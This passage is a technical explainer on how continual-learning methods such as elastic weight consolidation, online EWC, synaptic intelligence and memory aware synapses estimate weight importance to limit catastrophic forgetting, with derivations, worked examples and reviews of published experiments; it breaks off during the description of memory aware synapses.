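# Parameter importance estimates for protecting old weights in sequential training, and why they are hard to compute in deep networks

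## Forgetting in sequential training and what makes a weight important

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's abrupt loss of an old skill when it is trained on a new one. A network uses the same adjustable numbers, called weights, for every task, so a change that helps with a new task can worsen performance on an old one. Some remedies give each weight an importance estimate after training on the old task. This number measures how much performance on the old task would drop if that weight changed. Training on the new task then penalizes changes to weights with high estimates and leaves the others fairly free. The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) by Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind. A large share of studies in the field still use it as a baseline, according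 to van de Ven (2025) in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*.

The idea takes one line to write down. Getting good importance estimates for a network with millions of weights is much harder.

### How a new task overwrites an old one

Training starts from a loss function, which is high when the network's outputs are far from the right answers and low when they are close. One can picture the loss as a landscape with one dimension for every weight. The gradient lists the slope of that landscape along each weight, and gradient descent takes many small steps downhill:

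$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. If training goes well, it ends near a local minimum of the loss.

Suppose a network has learned task A and training switches to task B. Task B has its own loss over the same weights, and the gradient of that loss contains no information about A. A step that lowers the loss on B may therefore raise the loss on A, and nothing in the update rule detects this. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, illustrate this with split MNIST, a benchmark that divides handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Their network learns to tell zeros from ones almost perfectly, but after it has learned twos and threes, its accuracy on zeros and ones is close to chance. The same network learns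 all ten digits without trouble when the examples are shuffled together, so the forgetting comes from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity.

Forgetting can be very fast. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the early work, describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, then the 17 that involve adding two. Correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Forgetting isn't always this severe. Some networks that fail the old test relearn the old material quickly, so researchers often measure relearning time as well as error. When van de Ven ran split MNIST with no protection, the network still averaged 85% over the five tasks at the end, compared with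 99% with EWC.

If task A's examples were still available, forgetting would be easy to avoid by mixing them into the training for B and minimising the sum of the two losses. Continual learning, the field that studies training on a sequence of tasks, assumes that few or none of these examples are still available. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites the computing and storage needed to reuse all the old data, as well as privacy. The main alternative to importance penalties is replay, which mixes a few stored old examples, or artificial ones from a generative model, into the new training. Stored examples take up more space with every task, and a generative model can itself forget.

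Comparisons of these methods depend on the kind of test. In a task-incremental test, the network is told which task each input belongs to, so on split MNIST it only has to distinguish between two digits, such as two and three. In a class-incremental test, it isn't told the task and must choose among all the digits seen so far. The 85% and 99% above come from a task-incremental test, which is easier.

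### The penalty and its derivation

Without A's data, nobody can compute the loss on A while training on B. What an algorithm can do is record something about that loss at the end of task A, before the data disappear. Importance penalties record two numbers per weight and add them to the new task's loss in this form:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

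$L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on task B alone. $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\theta_i^*$ is its anchor, the value it had when task A ended. $\Omega_i$ is the importance estimate. The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much the whole sum counts relative to the new loss, and experimenters choose it by hand, usually after trying several values. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training, while a very large $\lambda$ keeps every weight with any importance at its anchor.

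Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs. It pulls each weight back towards its anchor with a force of $\lambda\,\Omega_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)$, and the springs are stiffer for weights that mattered more to A. Making all the springs equally stiff would protect A largely by preventing the network from learning B. The scheme also needs a good solution for B to exist near the anchor. Kirkpatrick and colleagues think this is likely in large networks, because many different weight settings give the same performance.

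Both the squares and a natural choice for $\Omega_i$ come from approximating the old loss near the anchor with a Taylor expansion, which replaces a complicated function by its value, slope and curvature at one point. Write $\delta = \theta - \theta^*$ for the distance the weights have moved. Then

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

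The first term is a constant and has no influence on training. In the next term, $g$ is the gradient of the old loss at the anchor, which is zero if training on A reached a minimum. That leaves the curvature term. $H$ is the Hessian, the square matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and written out in full the term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

A diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward when weight $i$ moves alone. An off-diagonal entry $H_{ij}$ measures how the effect of moving weight $i$ depends on how far weight $j$ has moved. The diagonal approximation discards the off-diagonal entries, which reduces the sum to $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2$. This is the penalty above with $\Omega_i = H_{ii}$ and $\lambda = 1$.

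The derivation therefore requires that the network has reached a minimum, that the weights stay near the anchor, and that the off-diagonal entries contribute little. Small weight changes make the neglected higher-order terms small relative to the quadratic ones, but they don't justify ignoring the off-diagonal entries, because $\delta_i\delta_j$ shrinks at the same rate as $\delta_i^2$.

Even in a network with two weights, a diagonal penalty can differ from the true damage to the old task. Suppose the old task depends only on the sum of the weights, and the old loss is $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)^2$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes to the weights. All four entries of the Hessian are then 2, but the diagonal penalty uses only the two on the diagonal and equals $\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2$. If one weight rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the old loss stays the same, but the penalty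 is 0.02. If both rise by 0.1, the old loss rises by 0.04, but the penalty is still 0.02.

People accept this because the Hessian of a network with $N$ weights has $N^2$ entries. A network with a million weights, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

### The Fisher information as a substitute for the Hessian

Even the diagonal of the exact Hessian has drawbacks. It requires second derivatives, and an entry can be negative if training stopped short of a minimum, in which case the penalty would reward the weight for leaving its anchor. EWC uses the Fisher information instead. Suppose a network assigns probability $p_\theta(y|x)$ to label $y$ given input $x$, and let the vector $s(x,y)$ hold the slope of the logarithm of that probability along each weight, taken at the anchor. The Fisher information is the matrix

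$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[s(x,y)\,s(x,y)^\top\right]$$

where the inputs $x$ come from the old task and the labels $y$ from the network's own predicted probabilities. The diagonal of $F$ is easier to describe as a procedure. Take an input from the old task and let the network compute its probabilities for each label. Draw a label at random from those probabilities. Work out how fast the log-probability of that label changes with each weight, square the result, and average over many inputs and draws. The procedure uses only first derivatives, which ordinary training computes anyway, and an average of squares can't be negative.

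For standard classifiers, the Hessian of the loss equals the Fisher information plus a correction, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. The correction multiplies each example's residual, the gap between the predicted probabilities and the true label, by the curvature of the network's logits, the raw class scores that it turns into probabilities. The correction shrinks as the residuals shrink, and it is zero for a network that fits its data perfectly. It is also zero for linear models such as logistic regression, whose logits have no curvature. But a deep network can reach a minimum and still make many errors on its training data, and there the two matrices may differ. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' statement that the Fisher information is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss near a minimum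 is therefore slightly too strong.

The Fisher information also has a meaning that doesn't depend on the Hessian. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\,\delta$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions before and after the change. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) bases its method on this property. The penalty can therefore be read as discouraging changes to the network's answers on old inputs, whether or not those answers were right. EWC's inventors preferred a Bayesian argument, which gives the same formula.

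Many programs use the true label from the data instead of a randomly drawn one. The result is called the empirical Fisher, but Kunstner and colleagues stress that it is not a statistical estimate of the Fisher information, because the labels come from the wrong distribution.

### Earlier uses of curvature

Researchers first used curvature to decide which weights a network could do without. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990) wanted to shrink a trained digit-reading network by deleting its least useful weights. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the loss again would have taken too long, so they used the Taylor expansion, keeping only the diagonal second-order terms. They estimated that setting a weight $u_k$ to zero raises the loss by $h_{kk}u_k^2/2$, where $h_{kk}$ is that weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian, and called this its saliency. The formula includes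 $u_k^2$ because deleting a weight moves it from $u_k$ to zero. A protected weight can change by any amount, so an importance penalty keeps the curvature but replaces $u_k^2$ with the square of the weight's actual change.

The network had about 2,600 free parameters, so its full Hessian would have had some 6.5 million entries, which Le Cun and colleagues considered enormous. Computing only the diagonal took about as much computation as a gradient. Their predictions of the loss held up well for the first 800 or so deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters. After that the real loss rose faster than predicted, which they attributed to the neglected off-diagonal entries and higher-order terms. This is a concern for methods that use the diagonal to protect old tasks, because training on a new task moves almost all the weights together, which makes it more like the late stage of pruning than the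 early one.

A few years later, Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* restored the discarded entries. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the inverse of the full Hessian to account for how the other weights can adjust when one is removed. They found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they examined, including a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In the XOR case they work through, Optimal Brain Damage removes a weight that the network needs, and retraining cannot repair the damage. Optimal Brain Surgeon chose correctly from every starting point they tried. The computation it requires grows with the number of training examples times the square of the number of weights, and the largest network in the paper started with 5,546 weights.

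French and Chater (2002) introduced curvature to the study of forgetting in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*. They used the same quadratic approximation of the old loss, but no longer had the old examples to compute it from. Instead, they fed random inputs through the trained network and treated its outputs as the correct answers. The error on these examples is zero by construction, so the Hessian reduces to products of first derivatives. In modern terms, this Hessian is the Fisher information for a squared-error loss, computed on random inputs.

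French and Chater tested their method on a network with 32 hidden units and two sets of four patterns designed to clash. After learning the new set, an ordinary network had an average error of 0.80 on the old one, while theirs had 0.38 and relearned the old set in 42% fewer passes. In a second experiment, a network learned the voting records of 20 members of Congress one after another. The average error improved by only 0.05, although relearning was about 45% faster. These are tiny networks, and it's doubtful that random inputs would work as well for photographs, which look nothing like noise. French and Chater noted that the computation required grew with the square of the number of weights. They suggested a diagonal version, close to elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in which it would grow only in proportion to the number of weights, but they didn't test it.

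Ruvolo and Eaton (2013), in *ELLA*, also replaced old training data with a second-order expansion, but kept the full matrix. ELLA builds the weights for each task by combining $k$ shared components, each with $d$ numbers, and revises the components as new tasks arrive. On its test problems, it nearly matched training on all tasks together and ran over 1,000 times faster. But the simplest way to revise the components inverts a matrix with $dk$ rows and columns, and even Ruvolo and Eaton's faster procedure takes time proportional to $d^3k^2$. This takes little computation for a model with a few dozen inputs, but with a million weights, $d^3$ alone is $10^{18}$. Ruvolo and Eaton developed the method for linear and logistic regression, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues later observed that it had mostly been used for those models.

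EWC avoided this limit by keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher information, so its running time grows in proportion to both the number of weights and the number of examples. In a large network, even the diagonal takes a lot of computation to calculate accurately, so people take shortcuts. EWC also scores weights one at a time, and Hassibi and Stork's results give good reason to expect trouble from this. Finally, every penalty that protects an old task also resists the next one, which reduces the network's plasticity, its ability to learn something new. French and Chater saw a mild form of this in the voting experiment, where their network learned the first few records more slowly than an ordinary one.

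## Elastic weight consolidation on permuted digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of digit-recognition tasks with scrambled pixels and then on a series of Atari games. Judging by its layer sizes, their Atari network had about 6.5 million weights, far more than the networks in the earlier work on curvature. They justified the penalty with Bayes' rule. For two tasks, this gives the same formula as the Taylor expansion, but it also explains where the penalty strength comes from and how to handle a third task.

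### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

Bayesian statistics treats the weights as unknown quantities and uses a probability distribution to describe what the data reveal about them. The distribution before any data arrive is the prior, $p(\theta)$, and the distribution afterwards is the posterior, $p(\theta|D)$. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is

$$\log p(\theta|D) = \log p(D|\theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log p(D)$$

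For an ordinary classifier, $\log p(D|\theta)$ is the negative of the training loss summed over all examples, so minimising the loss means looking for the weights that make the data most probable.

Now split the data into $D_A$ from task A and $D_B$ from task B, and assume that the two sets are independent once the weights are fixed. The rule becomes

$$\log p(\theta|D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B|\theta) + \log p(\theta|D_A) - \log p(D_B|D_A)$$

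The posterior after task A now serves as the prior for task B. The last term doesn't contain $\theta$, so training can ignore it. The first term needs only B's data, so A's data affects the result only through $p(\theta|D_A)$. A learner that could store this distribution exactly could discard A's data without losing information, and the order of the tasks would not affect the final posterior.

Nobody can store the posterior $p(\theta|D_A)$ exactly, because in a deep network it is a complicated function of millions of variables. EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The peak is the anchor $\theta_A^*$, where training on A ended. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of this Gaussian is the curvature term from the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\,\delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian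 of $-\log p(\theta|D_A)$, and it is also the Gaussian's precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance. For a single weight, precision is one divided by the variance. A precision of 100 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1, so A's data restrict the weight to a narrow range. If the precision is 0.01, the standard deviation is 10, and the weight could take almost any ordinary value without hurting performance on A.

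*On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) reworks the derivation and explains the remaining steps most clearly. If the network predicts task A almost perfectly, $H$ is roughly $N_A F$ plus the curvature of the original prior. The factor $N_A$, the number of examples in A, appears because the log-probability is a sum over examples while the Fisher information $F$ is an average. EWC ignores the original prior and keeps only the diagonal of $F$, which treats the weights as independent of one another. It also replaces $N_A$ with the adjustable number $\lambda$. This gives the same penalty as before, with $\Omega_i = F_i$.

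Taken literally, the derivation sets $\lambda$ to $N_A$ if $L_{\text{new}}$ is a sum over examples, and to $N_A/N_B$ if $L_{\text{new}}$ is an average, which is 1 for two tasks of equal size. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead searched for a value and chose 400 for Atari. Huszár describes choosing $\lambda$ freely as a way to control the approximation. With finite data, a Laplace approximation tends to be too narrow, by an amount that depends on the number of examples.

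### The algorithm

For two tasks, EWC works as follows:

1. Train the network on task A in the ordinary way.
2. Save a copy of the final weights as the anchor.
3. Use examples from A to compute the diagonal of the Fisher information, which gives each weight its importance $F_i$.
4. Discard A's data.
5. Train on task B, adding $\lambda F_i(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)$ to the gradient of each weight at every step.

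Implementations carry out step 3 differently, and van de Ven points out that neither the original paper nor most later ones explain how they did it.

Step 3 accounts for most of the extra computation, but a sample of the old data can be enough. On Atari, Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 100 small batches each time they computed the Fisher for a game. Step 5 adds only a few arithmetic operations per weight. The method stores each weight's current value, anchor and importance, which comes to about 20 million numbers for the Atari network.

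### Permuted digits

The first experiments used permuted MNIST, in which each task applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every digit image. The shuffled digits look like static to a person, but they are as easy for a fully connected network to learn as the originals because its architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours. Each task still requires a different solution.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three permutations in turn, with 20 passes through the data for each. They compared three ways of training:

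- With plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first task fell quickly once the second began, and it fell further with more training and more tasks.
- With an equal penalty on every weight, the first task suffered much less, but the network couldn't learn the second one properly.
- With EWC, the network learned the new tasks well and kept its accuracy on the old ones.

The important comparison is with the equal penalty, which has the same anchor and quadratic form as EWC and differs only in giving every weight the same importance. If the strengths of both penalties were well chosen, EWC's advantage must come from its importance estimates.

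Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with dropout on a longer sequence of permutations. Dropout switches off random units during training and had been one of the better defences against forgetting, but earlier work with such standard techniques had achieved reasonable results on at most two permutations. For each experiment, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and reported the best. To give dropout its best chance, they also stopped training on a task when the average validation error over all the permutations so far began to rise, and went back to the best weights found. A real continual learner couldn't do this because it requires held-out data from the old tasks. Even so, dropout did worse than EWC as tasks accumulated, while EWC's error grew only modestly.

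EWC could have achieved this by giving each task its own set of weights, or by reusing weights across tasks. To find out which, Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how far the Fisher matrices of two tasks overlapped. They scaled each matrix so that its diagonal summed to one and computed a standard distance between the two. For diagonal matrices with scaled entries $f_i$ and $g_i$, their measure of overlap simplifies to

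$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \sqrt{f_i\,g_i}$$

It is 0 if no weight matters to both tasks, and 1 if the two tasks distribute importance in the same proportions.

This test used a deeper network, with six hidden layers of 100 units, and two pairs of tasks. In one pair, the shuffle affected only an 8-by-8 square in the middle of the 28-by-28 image, and the overlap was high in every layer. In the other, it affected a 26-by-26 square, nearly the whole image, and the overlap was low in the early layers and rose towards the output. This makes sense because the early layers have to handle two different arrangements of pixels, while the late layers produce the same ten digit labels in both tasks.

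The shared labels also make permuted MNIST a fairly easy test. The network never has to add a new class or tell a digit in one task from a digit in another, and part of the old solution carries over unchanged. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018) argues more broadly that the design of the experiments behind EWC and similar methods has large blind spots that hide the methods' weaknesses, whatever the dataset. The permuted MNIST results do show that importance estimates can beat equal penalties in a small network, but they don't show much about how accurate the estimates are.

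### Ten Atari games in one network

Atari games were a much harder test. The experiments built on the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict from the screen image how much future reward each joystick action will bring. Separate DQNs had already reached human level on many games. Kirkpatrick and colleagues took 19 games on which a DQN could reach that level within 50 million frames. From these they randomly drew ten sets of ten games, and ran each set with four random seeds.

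A single network played the ten games in random order, for a long stretch at a time, and returned to each game several times. At regular intervals, the experimenters tested it on all ten without letting it learn from the test. They scored each game so that random play earned 0 and human-level play earned 1, and capped scores at 1, so the highest possible total was 10.

With plain training, the network lost each game when the next began, and its total score never reached 1. EWC let it learn and retain several games, though its total score stayed below what ten separate DQNs would have achieved.

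Several design choices besides the penalty contributed a good deal to the Atari results. The network had about four times as many weights as a standard DQN. Each game had its own small set of adjustable offsets and multipliers in every layer, and its own store of recent experience to learn from. A separate model inferred from the screen which game was running, accurately enough that supplying the true label improved the score only modestly. The penalty for a game took effect only after 20 million frames of that game.

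Scores with and without EWC began to differ only when the network returned to games that the penalty already protected. The Atari experiment therefore shows that a network can accumulate skills over several rounds of practice, which is easier than retaining each game after seeing it once.

### Noise on the weights that seemed not to matter

One possible reason for the gap between EWC and ten separate networks was that the importance estimates were wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked them by training an agent on a single game, adding random noise to its weights and recording how the score fell as the noise grew. They played ten full games for each measurement and drew new noise at every time step. The noise came in three forms:

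- Uniform noise disturbed every weight by the same amount on average.
- Inverse-Fisher noise disturbed weights more if their estimated importance was low, which imitates the changes that EWC allows. Its variance was the inverse of the Fisher plus a constant, since a weight with zero importance would otherwise receive infinite noise.
- Null-space noise disturbed only the weights that the Fisher rated as having no effect at all on the network's output.

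Inverse-Fisher noise did less damage than uniform noise of the same size, whichever game the agent had learned, so the diagonal of the Fisher contains information about which weights matter. If the estimates had been right, null-space noise would have done no damage. But it lowered the score as much as inverse-Fisher noise did, so evidently the agent needed some of the weights that had been rated unimportant.

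Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that the method is overconfident that certain weights are unimportant, and they thought this was probably its main limitation. They also described the problem as underestimating the uncertainty of the weights, which is confusing because the Gaussian approximation is too wide for these particular weights. It gives a weight with zero Fisher information infinite variance, and so places no limit on its value, when the old task in fact restricts it.

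The experiment doesn't reveal where the false zeros come from, but some explanations are more likely than others. If a weight's diagonal entry is exactly zero, its gradient was zero on every example, and then all its off-diagonal entries in the Fisher are zero as well. Restoring the discarded interactions wouldn't help such a weight. (It might help one whose importance was merely very small.)

A more likely cause is that the Fisher describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the anchor. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If the input to such a unit is slightly negative for every example in the old task, a tiny change to one of its incoming weights leaves the output at zero, so the gradient and the Fisher are zero too. A larger change can switch the unit on, and its output then disrupts the layers after it. Sampling could also be a cause, since a weight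 that matters only in a rare situation will look irrelevant if none of the sampled screens show it.

For protecting old tasks, a false zero is worse than an estimate that is too high. Overestimating a weight's importance wastes some of the network's capacity, because the penalty resists changes that would have been harmless. But if the importance is wrongly estimated as zero, there is no penalty, and training on the new task can move the weight any distance. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, since any number times zero is still zero. Huszár's version of the derivation partly fixes this by keeping the original prior, which adds the same small constant to the importance of every weight. Every weight is then at least weakly protected, though this also adds some resistance to weights that really are free to change.

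The random noise used in the test doesn't reproduce the effect of training on a new task, which pushes weights steadily in whatever direction lowers the new loss. The test also measures damage to a single game, so it can't show how much of the shortfall across ten games came from bad estimates. The ten games also had to share one network of fixed size, and the penalties from earlier games made later ones harder to learn. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested that Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight during training, might give better estimates than curvature at a single point.

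### The third task

The derivation so far covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that EWC tries to keep the weights close to the solutions for both A and B. This can be done with two separate penalties or with one, because the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself quadratic. On Atari they added a new penalty for each game, anchored at the current weights. Huszár showed that adding penalties this way doesn't follow from Bayes' rule and counts the earliest tasks too heavily.

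A network with one weight, $\theta$, is enough to show the problem. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ on task A and $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 2)^2$ on task B. The loss on task A is lowest when the weight is 0, and the loss on task B is lowest when it is 2. Both losses have a curvature of 1, so the weight's importance is 1 for both tasks, and $\lambda$ can be 1 as well.

Training on A ends at 0. Training on B with A's penalty then minimises

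$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$$

The minimum is at $\theta = 1$, which is also the best compromise between the two tasks, so EWC works as intended here.

Before task C begins, the method has to replace both old losses with penalties. Two separate penalties have anchors at 0, where training on A ended, and at 1, where training on B ended. Their sum is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 = (\theta - 0.5)^2 + \text{constant}$$

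The combined spring pulls towards 0.5, although the best value for A and B together is 1. Task B alone would have moved the weight to 2, but A's penalty held it at 1, so the anchor at 1 already accounts for A. Adding A's penalty again counts A twice. The resulting bias is larger than "double-counting" suggests, because the average of 0 and 2 is 0.5 only if A counts three times as much as B.

The correct calculation applies the Laplace approximation to the whole posterior after B. At $\theta = 1$ the two losses together have a curvature of 2, so the method needs one penalty with strength 2 and its anchor at 1:

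$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\,(\theta - 1)^2 = (\theta - 1)^2$$

This differs from the true combined loss on A and B only by a constant. If task C has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 4)^2$, the single penalty leads to $\theta = 2$, the best compromise among 0, 2 and 4, while the separate penalties lead to about 1.67.

In general, Huszár's version keeps one anchor, which is the weights after the latest task, and one running total of importance:

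$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\Big(\sum_t \lambda_t F_{t,i}\Big)(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{latest},i}^*)^2$$

The inner sum runs over all earlier tasks. Older anchors and the Fisher values of individual tasks are no longer needed, so storage stays constant regardless of the number of tasks.

Separate penalties are still useful if an old dataset may come back, because the learner can then drop that dataset's penalty and compute a better one. Huszár shows how to correct the anchors for this purpose. In the example, the corrected anchor for B is 2, the value the weight would have taken if trained on B alone, and penalties centered at 0 and 2 add up to the right total.

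The bias may be hard to notice in experiments because a larger $\lambda$ for later tasks can offset it, and a search over penalty strengths may find such values without showing why they work. Huszár ran no experiments to measure the size of the bias. *Three types of incremental learning*, a comparison of continual-learning methods, still defines EWC with a separate penalty for each earlier task.

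### Online EWC

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, turned the single penalty into a practical method called online EWC and added a decay factor, $\gamma$, which is less than 1. After task $k$, the method updates the total importance of each weight by

$$F_k^* = \gamma F_{k-1}^* + F_k$$

It moves the anchor to the latest weights and penalizes changes during the next task with importance $\gamma F_k^*$. Each old task's contribution therefore shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each new task. After 50 tasks, the first task retains about 8% of its original contribution if $\gamma = 0.95$ and about 61% if $\gamma = 0.99$.

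Online EWC's decay began as a way to handle repeated tasks. When a task repeats, the learner should remove its old contribution to the total importance before adding a new one, or it will count the task twice. That would require a separate record for every task. Online EWC instead reduces the whole total slightly whenever the task changes, so it doesn't need to know which task it is learning. The decay also makes forgetting gradual and frees capacity for new tasks. Without it, the total importance can only grow, and EWC works badly once the network runs out of capacity.

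Schwarz and colleagues also rescaled each task's Fisher before adding it to the total, because its overall size varies from task to task for reasons that have little to do with how much protection a task should get. A weight's protection then depends on its importance relative to the other weights in the same task.

Schwarz and colleagues tested the method on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, treating each alphabet as one task. The network went through the whole sequence up to five times. The table gives average test accuracy over all 50 alphabets and their parameter count for each method. They tuned the settings based on the result after five passes.

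| Method | After one pass | After five passes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 26.2% | 60.7% | 217,000 |
| EWC with separate penalties | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC | 70.0% | 79.2% | 446,000 |
| Progress & Compress | 70.3% | 82.8% | 659,000 |
| One network per alphabet | 88.3% | not applicable | 5.68 million |

Progress & Compress is a larger system built around online EWC. One network learns each new task freely. A second network then learns to imitate the first, while online EWC protects what the second network learned from earlier tasks.

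Both forms of EWC prevent a great deal of forgetting. The difference in their accuracy after one pass is too small to be meaningful, because accuracy varied by several percentage points with the order of the alphabets. Online EWC needs far less storage. EWC with separate penalties needed almost twice as many parameters as 50 separate networks, which were also more accurate. Even this count looks low, since it seems to include only one stored number per weight for each old task. Storing both an anchor and an importance value would bring the total to about 22 million, compared with about 650,000 for online EWC.

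Moving the anchor can make old importance estimates inaccurate in a deep network, because the Fisher changes as the weights move. The one-weight example doesn't show this problem because its curvature is the same everywhere, so A's importance is still correct after the weight has moved from 0 to 1. In a deep network, every old contribution to the running total was computed at earlier weights, and recomputing it at the current ones would require the old data. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* starts from a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights during training, and recovers online EWC in the limit where that Gaussian shrinks to a single point. Without the Gaussian's width, the method can't account for how the loss behaves further from the anchor.

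Huszár's argument also depends on training reaching a minimum of the new loss plus the penalty on each task. If training stops early, the latest weights aren't the best compromise between the old tasks and the new one, and anchoring the penalty to them can preserve the error. Schwarz and colleagues examined this on five permuted-MNIST tasks, using a deliberately small network with two hidden layers of 30 units. They left the settings untuned to imitate a problem too hard for the network to solve fully.

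With 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, separate penalties gave higher accuracy than online EWC on every task. With 10,000 steps, the old anchors in the separate penalties made the most recent tasks harder to retain. Online EWC still retained older tasks poorly, though better than training with no penalty. Huszár calculated that separate penalties give early tasks too much weight, but when training is short, the extra weight can compensate for an anchor that has moved away from the weights learned on those tasks.

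## Synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses: importance from the training path and from output sensitivity

EWC measures importance after training on the old task, at a single setting of the weights, and needs an extra pass through old examples. Two other methods from 2017 keep the quadratic penalty but measure importance differently. Synaptic intelligence (SI) adds up, during training, how much each weight has contributed to lowering the loss. Memory aware synapses (MAS) measures how much the network's output changes when each weight changes, and needs no labels.

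Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, found that on two standard benchmarks the SI and MAS scores are both close to the square root of the Fisher information. The two methods therefore protect similar weights on these benchmarks, even though they are based on very different ideas. SI's score is close to this value because of an error in how SI estimates the quantity it is meant to measure.

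### Synaptic intelligence: credit along the training path

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, start from a single training step. If the loss has slope $g_i$ along weight $i$ and the weight moves by a small amount $\Delta\theta_i$, the loss changes by about $g_i\,\Delta\theta_i$. Adding these products over the whole of training gives the weight's share of the total fall in loss:

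$$\omega_i = -\sum_t g_i(t)\,\Delta\theta_i(t)$$

The minus sign makes a fall in the loss count as positive. With exact gradients and infinitely small steps, the sum becomes a path integral, and the shares of all the weights add up to the total fall. If the loss drops from 2.3 to 0.1, the shares add up to 2.2.

A large share doesn't always call for strong protection, because a weight can earn one by travelling a long way down a gentle slope. SI therefore divides by the square of the distance between the weight's values at the start and end of the task:

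$$\Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{(\theta_i^{\text{end}} - \theta_i^{\text{start}})^2 + \xi}$$

The small constant $\xi$ keeps the ratio finite for weights that barely moved. SI adds $c\sum_i\Omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$ to the new loss, where $c$ is the penalty strength. With $c = 1$ and $\xi = 0$, returning a weight to its starting value adds a penalty equal to the fall in loss that SI attributes to that weight.

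For one weight and a quadratic loss, the penalty can reproduce the old loss exactly. Suppose the loss is $2\theta^2$ and training takes the weight from 3 to 0. The loss falls by 18 and the squared distance is 9, so $\Omega = 2$ and the penalty is $2\theta^2$. Zenke and colleagues analysed quadratic losses with many weights. If the Hessian is diagonal, SI's score is proportional to the curvature along each weight. Otherwise, the path integral still matches the Hessian's diagonal, up to a constant, on average over random starting points. They expected no such simple relation in deep networks, where the curvature changes along the path.

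Using the whole training path may give SI an advantage over EWC. EWC doesn't protect a weight whose gradient is zero on every old example at the anchor, but SI can still protect it if it helped lower the loss earlier in training.

SI also takes little computation. Ordinary training already computes the gradient and the step, so the tally adds only one multiplication and one addition per weight at each step. EWC needs a separate pass, and computing the Fisher information exactly means summing over every possible label, which takes longer with more classes.

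On ten permuted-digit tasks, SI was about as accurate as EWC in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' published results. Zenke and colleagues also tested SI on a harder sequence of small photographs, starting with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and continuing with five sets of ten classes from CIFAR-100. SI beat unprotected training on every task except the last. On the five CIFAR-100 tasks, it also matched or beat networks trained from scratch on one task alone, so earlier learning seems to have helped with later tasks.

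### Memory aware synapses: sensitivity of the output

MAS, which Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Memory Aware Synapses*, ignores the loss and asks how much the network's output would change if a weight changed. If $f(x)$ is the list of outputs for input $x$, the score is

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \lVert f(x_k)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

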